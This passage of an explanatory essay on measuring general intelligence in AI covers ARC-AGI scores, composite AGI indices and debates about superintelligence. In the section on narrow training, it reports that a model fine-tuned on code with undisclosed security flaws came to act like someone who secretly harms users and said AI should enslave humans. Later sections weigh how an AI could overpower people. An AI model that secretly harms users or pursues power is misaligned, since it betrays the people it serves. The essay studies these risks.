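where ε is the error rate in separate practice and C measures how poorly that practice covers the situations in the combined task. In this example C is 50, because the handover occurs once per task but makes up only 1/50 of the practice. The limit is therefore 50 × 0.02, or 100%. Even if the practice covers the situations as well as possible, C is at least the number of steps. With ten steps and a 5% error rate, that gives the 50% failure rate from the earlier example.

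The same pattern appeared in a small trial in which the model had to make one or several calls to software tools, so the result is more likely to apply beyond list puzzles. Practising combinations taught the model to combine skills it already had, but gave only modest gains on tasks that required new ones, such as building similar structures in several dimensions.

Training skills separately can still reduce the number of examples a model needs to learn to combine them. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) describes experiments in which some models first learned the separate skills that a more complex kind of reasoning needs. They then needed less than 10% of the combined examples to match models trained on all of them. This is compatible with He and colleagues' result, because these models still got some practice at combining the skills. Separate training seems to prepare models for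 that practice, but not to replace it.

Models can fail to combine skills because they don't recognise which ones a task needs. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) gave models examples of simple and combined tasks in the prompt, and found that success depended on matching each basic skill to the right step. This resembles Newell's missing control structure, because a model can have the right operations but lack a way to select them in the right order.

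### Narrow training with wider effects

Conversely, training meant for one capability can change how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which a user asked for help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without disclosing the flaw. When asked a selected set of questions about other subjects, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

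Another copy learned from the same flawed code, but in its examples the user said the code was for a class on computer security. That copy did not become hostile, so the code alone was not the cause. The best explanation is that the first copy had learned something more general, such as how to act like someone who secretly harms the user.

Training on harmless data can also have side effects. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on an ordinary collection of instructions and answers. Afterward, it gave harmful answers to about 32% of dangerous requests, up from about 6%.

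These are mostly changes in what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. They still show that the parts of a trained network can be strongly coupled in ways nobody designed. An engineer who improves a model's coding and retests only its coding could miss a serious change. However, neither study shows that all narrow training has wide effects, and the security class example shows that a small difference in the data can greatly change the result.

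### ARC-AGI, and the difference between a model and a system

François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to isolate one capability, learning something new efficiently. Each puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Many puzzles in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, combine several rules. The third, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a system has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning.

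| Test | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5%, OpenAI's o3, December 2024 | 98%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | A few per cent to about 20%, reasoning models, 2025 | Above 90%, best models, July 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | At most 0.5%, best models at its release, March 2026 | 30.2%, Claude Opus 5, July 2026; 62.7% or 99.9%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the first test, while its preview version scored only 0.37% on the third, ARC-AGI-3. People can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3. Being able to work out a rule from a complete set of examples evidently did not enable the model to explore a game and discover its rules. If both tests measure efficient learning, each also measures very different things. But the gap closed quickly, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a permanent limit.

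Astra's two scores come from the same model on the same day. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported them in September 2026 in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The difference was the harness, the software around a model that manages its context (the information available to it at each step), memory, tools and repeated calls. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which used features designed by OpenAI to manage context.

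Context matters in a game that takes many moves. A player who forgets what a button did has to try it again, but one who remembers every detail may have trouble finding the important ones. A notebook would similarly help the household manager do her accounts better, but it can't do them itself, so it makes little sense to ask how much of the finished budget is due to the notebook alone.

The Standard score is better for comparing models, and ARC Prize treats it that way. Astra's 62.7% is more than twice Claude Opus 5's July score, so the harness can't explain all of Astra's progress. The 99.9% is a better guide to what someone could do with Astra and OpenAI's harness together. To find out whether the harness suits Astra specifically, testers would have to try it with other models. If they all gained about 37 points, the improvement would look fairly general, but if only Astra gained, the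 interaction between the model and the harness would matter more.

OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. Chollet explained why in December 2024, when o3 did well on the first version of the test. He said that passing ARC does not amount to AGI, and that we will know AGI has arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. On that view, a high score on any one test is not enough, because someone may still be able to design another that AI fails. ARC Prize has done so twice since o3's result.

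## What a composite view implies for progress towards general intelligence

If no single test can establish that a system has general intelligence, researchers can list the capacities that general intelligence needs and test each one. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does this with ten domains. It defines an AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the field's reliance on them.

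### The ten-domain AGI score

The domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which combines Carroll's hierarchy of abilities with earlier work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn. Each domain is worth ten points, and a system that scored all 100 would count as AGI.

| Domain | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
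| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out the area of a rectangle inside a quarter-circle | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a two-week trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the user's grocery list | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
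| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Neither model earned a point for storing long-term memories. The tests involve recalling, for example, an address the user mentioned earlier in the day or the ending of a draft novel from the day before. GPT-5 could use whatever was in the current conversation but, much like Henry Molaison, couldn't remember it afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues also call this problem amnesia. Both models also scored zero for avoiding invented facts, which is worth four of the ten points for retrieval.

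Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, and they expect graders to use the best tests available. That makes it harder for a company to train on the answers, but two graders could give the same model different totals. The tests are also in English and leave out physical skills.

The equal weights are a bigger problem, because they make the total depend on how the domains are divided. Someone might merge knowledge, reading and mathematics on the grounds that people learn all three at school. That would leave eight equally weighted domains instead of ten, and GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to 47%. Merging the three memory domains instead would raise it to 65%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. GPT-5 would still score higher than GPT-4 on almost any weighting, because it did as well or better in every domain.

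Taking the list from human psychology may also leave out some abilities, because psychologists found these domains by studying how people's scores differ. For example, nearly every adult notices when someone changes the subject, so a test of that would hardly separate one person from another and might never lead to its own domain, even though an AI system could be bad at it.

The project's website gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which is now more than a year old, so Hendrycks and colleagues have not provided a score for the leading models of 2026. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, plausibly expects GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory, when it runs in a harness that lets it work as an agent.

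The missing points are not equally hard to gain, so a straight line would be a poor forecast of the total. A line from 27% in March 2023 through 57% in August 2025 would reach 100% in early 2029. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* sorts possible advances into three sizes: ordinary engineering, a breakthrough like the first reasoning models of 2024, and a change as large as the pretrained transformer. If memory storage needs one of the larger advances, the total could climb quickly to about 90% and then stop.

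### Google DeepMind's profiles

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a different list. They think earlier efforts, including the ten-domain score, cover too little of human cognition and lack good comparisons with people. Shane Legg, who helped define intelligence as a single quantity, is a co-author.

Their list has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. They add two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, because testing the eight separately doesn't measure how well a system uses them together. They treat speed separately, since it depends partly on hardware.

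Testers give the system a broad set of private tasks for each of ten faculties. They give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They then report the percentage of those adults the system beats on each faculty, without combining the ten percentages into a total.

One of the milestones is a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties. Most adults would not meet it. If scores on the faculties were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would be above the median on every one. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, one in eleven would. So a system could miss the milestone and still have a better profile than most adults.

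Scoring a system by the percentage of people it outperforms can also exaggerate small differences. Suppose nearly everyone recognises between 97% and 99% of everyday objects in photographs. A system that recognises 96% would rank below almost everyone, although its users might never notice the difference.

Burnell and colleagues published no scores for real systems. They found few good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to create the missing tests.

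Testers using either list have to decide what to do about tools. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole AI system, including its built-in tools, since that is what people will use. But if the system looks up a historical date on the internet, the test no longer measures its memory for history. They suggest at least giving the human sample the same tools.

### How to combine the scores

Anyone who does want a total has to choose a rule for combining the domains, and the choice depends on whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) puts the usual rules into one formula. For n domains with scores s₁ to sₙ, the total is

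((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. Lower values of p give weak domains more influence, until only the weakest counts.

| Rule | p | Nine domains at 90%, one at 0% | Nine at 90%, one at 10% | Belief about substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
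| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 81% | 82% | A gain in any domain makes up for an equal loss in another |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0% | 72% | Strengths make up for a weakness, but not for a complete absence |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0% | 50% | Strengths make up for only a little of a serious weakness |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0% | 10% | Strengths make up for nothing |

Someone who believes that a single general ability produces all ten scores has a good reason to use the arithmetic mean. On that view, each score is an imperfect measurement of the same ability, and averaging cancels some of the errors. Someone who thinks the capacities are coupled should prefer a lower p. Someone who thinks the capacities are independent may see no reason to combine the scores.

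Hendrycks and colleagues seem to believe that a mind is limited by its weakest components, since they compare it to an engine with that limitation, but they add up the scores. They warn that the total can mislead, because a system that scored 90% overall and zero for memory storage would be seriously impaired, so they recommend publishing the whole profile with the total.

The stricter rules, however, can exaggerate small gains. If GPT-5 had scored one out of ten for memory storage instead of zero, its arithmetic mean would have risen from 57% to 58%, but its geometric mean would have jumped from 0% to 49%. A rule this sensitive to the difference between zero and a very low score is a bad guide to progress, especially when people grade the tests by hand. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* suggests combining the results over a range of p, which makes the jump smaller, but someone still has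 to choose the range.

It may be better to ask which capacities each task needs. Running a household, unlike translating a letter, requires remembering what happened last week. If 30% of tasks depend on remembering earlier days, a system without that memory might fail all of those and complete 90% of the others, or 63% of all tasks. This is lower than the arithmetic mean of 81% and much higher than the minimum of 0%, and it would change if people wanted the system for different work.

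### Bottlenecks at work

Similar arithmetic limits how much an uneven system can speed up a job. Suppose a software project takes 100 hours, of which 40 are coding and 60 are for deciding what to build, checking it and talking to customers. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the 40 hours become 4 and the project takes 64 hours. The whole job is then about 1.56 times faster (100/64). In general, if a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster, the speed-up is

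1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Even if the coding took no time at all, the project would still take 60 hours, so the speed-up could never exceed 1.67.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found such a gap. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. The formula would give the same 30% if coding were about 36% of the work and became 2.8 times faster. A bottleneck could therefore explain the gap, but programmers might also be writing more code than they need, or putting more into each release. The lack of extra downloads may have nothing to do with AI's weaknesses, because people have only so much use for new software.

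Some parts of research are harder to hand over to AI than coding. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

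We would expect this if research also requires judgement about which experiments are worth doing and what their results mean. But two projects are a small sample, and researchers may judge someone else's answer to their own question harshly. Both models also have stronger successors. The study is better evidence that a gap can exist between engineering skill and research judgement than it is of how long the gap will last.

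### How strong capabilities can help weak ones

The speed-up formula assumes that the work stays the same. If coding becomes much faster, a team can write programs that do some of the checking people used to do by hand, and the 60 hours will shrink too. A strong capability can partly substitute for a weak one, as it did for the Indian children who did sums with an imaginary abacus.

Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010), in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, thought people use strong abilities to make up for weak ones all the time. Evolution gave humans excellent vision but little talent for long mental arithmetic, so they use pictures and symbols to think about abstract things. Salamon and colleagues concluded that many different sets of specific abilities might approximate general intelligence. If so, lacking one ability on someone's list of ten may not hold a system back much.

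Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. Their main example is a model that handles a long project by keeping everything in its context, because it can't store memories. A standard transformer compares each word in its context with the others, so fifty times as much text takes about 2,500 times as many comparisons. Hendrycks and colleagues say the method will fail when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience.

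However, a system doesn't have to keep everything. It can write notes, summarise them and look up what it needs, much as people with amnesia use a notebook. GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points higher on ARC-AGI-3 in a harness with OpenAI's own way of managing context, so managing context better can make a large difference to the same model, at least in games. It is harder to know whether notes are enough for a year's work as a lawyer, for example, because a lawyer also gets better at judging clients and may not be able to write down how.

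Strong capabilities can also help engineers build the missing ones. Suppose a good long-term memory would take researchers six years to develop, and 40% of that work is coding. Coding ten times faster would cut the time to about 3.8 years, and AI that could also choose good experiments would shorten it further. On the composite view, progress could therefore still be fast, but its pace would depend heavily on which capabilities come first, and those that speed up research matter most.

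### Uneven profiles

In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell writes that AI systems excel at some problems and fail at others that look similar. She says a person's ability at one skill often predicts their ability at similar skills, but this isn't true of AI.

One of Mitchell's examples is a school problem about a boy who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The answer is 190. Adding that five of Sunday's kiwis were rather small doesn't change the answer, but a model may treat the remark as an instruction to subtract five and answer 185. Mitchell reports that researchers at Apple tried such changes on several models in 2025, and all of them did substantially worse. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested, so the problem better illustrates how a model can fail than what today's models get wrong.

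Her claim can be true despite the strong correlations between benchmarks, because those correlations only compare models with one another. Suppose three models score 90%, 80% and 70% on hard mathematics, and 30%, 20% and 10% on counting objects in a picture. The correlation is 1, so the mathematics scores predict which model will count best. But all three are far worse at counting than at mathematics, which would surprise someone who expected them to resemble human mathematicians.

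In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call a mind's pattern of abilities "familiar" if it resembles ours and "strange" if it doesn't. They define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but without a formula. They expect AI to combine superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply this to adversarial images, which researchers alter too slightly for people to notice but enough to make an object-recognition program give the wrong answer. Critics have taken these mistakes as proof that such programs never learned what the objects are. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who found that the programs respond consistently to real patterns in the images that people don't notice. Humans have blind spots too, and we don't treat optical illusions as proof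 that people lack intelligence.

They conclude that an obvious failure doesn't, on its own, show that a system lacks general ability. Suppose 90% of systems without much general ability would fail a certain easy-looking question, but so would 60% of strange systems that have plenty. A failure then multiplies the odds against general ability by only 1.5. If only 1% of capable people would fail the same question, a person's failure would multiply the odds by 90. Critics who treat the two cases alike read too much into a single mistake. Ten such failures, if independent, would multiply the odds against the system by about 58. Even one blind spot could make a system unfit to drive a car, whatever it implies about general ability.

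By the same reasoning, an excellent test score doesn't establish general ability. Among people, IQ scores may go along with many other capacities, but that pattern need not hold for AI, and Dhar and colleagues give some evidence that it doesn't. They compared models' scores on the ARC puzzles with their ratings on LMArena, where users choose the better of two answers, and found that a model with a higher ARC score often did not have a higher rating. This evidence is modest, because users may prefer a friendly answer to a clever one.

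Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject any single scale of intelligence. They say one weighting of tasks might put a system's intelligence at 3.56, while another that is about as plausible would give a very different number. They are right about comparisons between people and machines, whose strengths differ so much. The objection is weaker for AI models with similar profiles, because when their scores rise and fall together, most sensible weightings rank them in nearly the same order. The Epoch Capabilities Index can therefore be useful for ranking models, even though it doesn't settle whether any of them is more intelligent than a person.

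### Forecasts from 2010

Salamon and colleagues worked out what two opposing views of intelligence would imply for the future of AI. John McCarthy, who named the field, had joked that human-level AI might need "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", meaning that a few great ideas would come first and the engineering afterwards. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby compared the human mind to a Swiss army knife, with many tools for particular problems.

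| | If intelligence has a simple theory | If it is a collection of special solutions | By October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of progress | A conceptual breakthrough | More hardware or many small tricks | A few general methods, far more computation and a lot of engineering |
| Warning | Little | A long, gradual approach | Years of visible progress, with rapid jumps on some tests |
| Contribution of neuroscience | People see why the brain works and build AI on the same principles | People copy the brain's methods without fully understanding them | Neural networks owe something to the brain, but mostly developed separately |
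| AI that designs AI | Far better at it than people, so growth may be sudden | Progress stays gradual | Agents do much of the coding; growth beyond human level is untested |
| Safety | People may be able to prove a powerful AI safe | AI is a black box, too complicated for proofs | Researchers can trace some steps inside a model but can't prove it safe |

They thought their evidence favoured a simple theory, but only weakly. If intelligence required many separate tricks, they argued, evolution could not increase it by adding more of the same brain tissue, any more than someone could produce the second half of a phone book by editing the first. But brain size correlates with intelligence among people, among rats and across species. Complex learning also evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates, so it can't be very hard to evolve. And a learning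 algorithm that would eventually match any other predictor, given unlimited data and computing power, fits into fewer than 100 lines of code.

None of this evidence is very strong. Among people, the correlation between brain size and intelligence is only about 0.3, so brain size accounts for about a tenth of the differences in intelligence. A bigger brain might also have a larger version of every specialised part. Salamon and colleagues pointed out that the short learning algorithm, like AIXI, needs unlimited computing power. As evidence for the other side, they noted that potato farming and Arabic numerals made whole societies more effective, as the scientific method did, and that Google's early success owed much to PageRank, a specialised method for ordering web pages.

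Their idea about brain tissue looks more plausible now that language models have gained so many capabilities by growing larger and learning from more text. If intelligence were a collection of unrelated tricks, this should not have worked so easily.

The forecast that goes with a simple theory has still failed in one important respect. Salamon and colleagues treated intelligence as more or less "intelligible", and expected that people who could design it from simple principles would also understand the result. A short program can specify how to train a language model, yet nobody fully understands the network that training produces. The first row of the table therefore partly fits a simple theory, while the last row fits a collection of special solutions. A simple method for making a mind may still produce a very complicated one, and its maker can't count on being able to prove it safe.

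It is still unclear whether AI's general capability could grow suddenly. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 62.7% in about six months, but a jump on one test doesn't show that every capability jumped. Salamon and colleagues' argument for a sudden rise also requires AI to be much better than people at designing AI, and the rejected NeurIPS projects suggest that, in mid-2026, AI lacked at least some of the judgement this requires.

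### Whether superintelligence needs a single scale

Kevin Kelly, a founder of *Wired* magazine, draws a more radical conclusion from the composite view. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, he argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. Nobody calls a squirrel superhuman either, though it can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do.

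He also thinks designers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. He points out that after two hundred years of industry, machines as a group beat people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. He predicts that with AI, too, "no one entity will do all we do better".

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, uses the example of a centre fielder in baseball. The position requires running, throwing, judging pitches and hitting, yet every major-league player is better at all of them than the writer. "Better" therefore has a clear meaning even when there are many dimensions. A reader objected in the comments that people know what skills a centre fielder needs, but not what skills make up intelligence.

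Kelly is clearly wrong that the phrase has no meaning, though he could still be right that nothing will ever fit it. The more dimensions there are, the harder it is for a machine to beat people on all of them. If a machine had a 90% chance of beating people on each of 50 unrelated dimensions, its chance of beating them on all 50 would be about 0.5%. Kelly's point about trade-offs is weaker. A general system can beat specialists, as early language models did, and it can also use a calculator or a chess program when it needs one.

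An AI could be dangerous without outperforming people at everything. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees that intelligence isn't a single quantity. It argues that the same is true of animal intelligence, yet humans still far surpass chimpanzees, and that AI could surpass people by a similar margin despite having limits and bottlenecks.

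Chimpanzees even have some advantages over humans. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that Ayumu, a young chimpanzee, remembered the positions of briefly displayed numerals better than university students, although later studies found that people could catch up with practice. No one thinks this kind of memory helps chimpanzees keep their forests. Humans control what happens to them because of a few capabilities, such as planning, making tools and cooperating in large groups.

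This answers Kelly's argument about scales, but it doesn't show that AI will open such a gap. Human power over chimpanzees also depends heavily on knowledge accumulated over thousands of years, and a person who grew up alone in a forest would not get to the moon. For the same reason, Kelly says that thinking alone won't cure cancer, because someone has to do the experiments. So the useful questions are which capabilities a system would need to overpower people, whether it could have all of them at once, and whether people could exploit the ones it lacked. For example, a system with a poor memory might fail at a year-long plan unless it kept good notes.

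Eric Drexler, an engineer, doubts that these capabilities have to belong to one system. In AI Prospects' *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, he describes AI as a pool of resources. One model designs proteins, another proves theorems, and people can copy, update and connect them. He also separates learning from doing. We call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, but we call an adult intelligent because of what he can do, even if amnesia stops him from learning anything new. Developers can train a model on data they have checked, test it and then deploy it without letting it change itself. He argues that even superhuman AI could take this form, so the main question is what people should do with it.

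Drexler is right that a composite intelligence can be spread over many separate services. But something has to decide which service to use and when, which is the control structure that Newell found missing from psychology. If people make those decisions, they keep control but become the slow part of the work, like the 60 hours that aren't coding. A company that wants to go faster therefore has a reason to hand the decisions to AI as well. Drexler accepts that powerful agents are possible but thinks they offer surprisingly little that a well-organised pool of services can't. Developers have nevertheless put a great deal of effort into agents that choose their own steps and tools, so an AI agent may well end up coordinating the services even if this isn't necessary.
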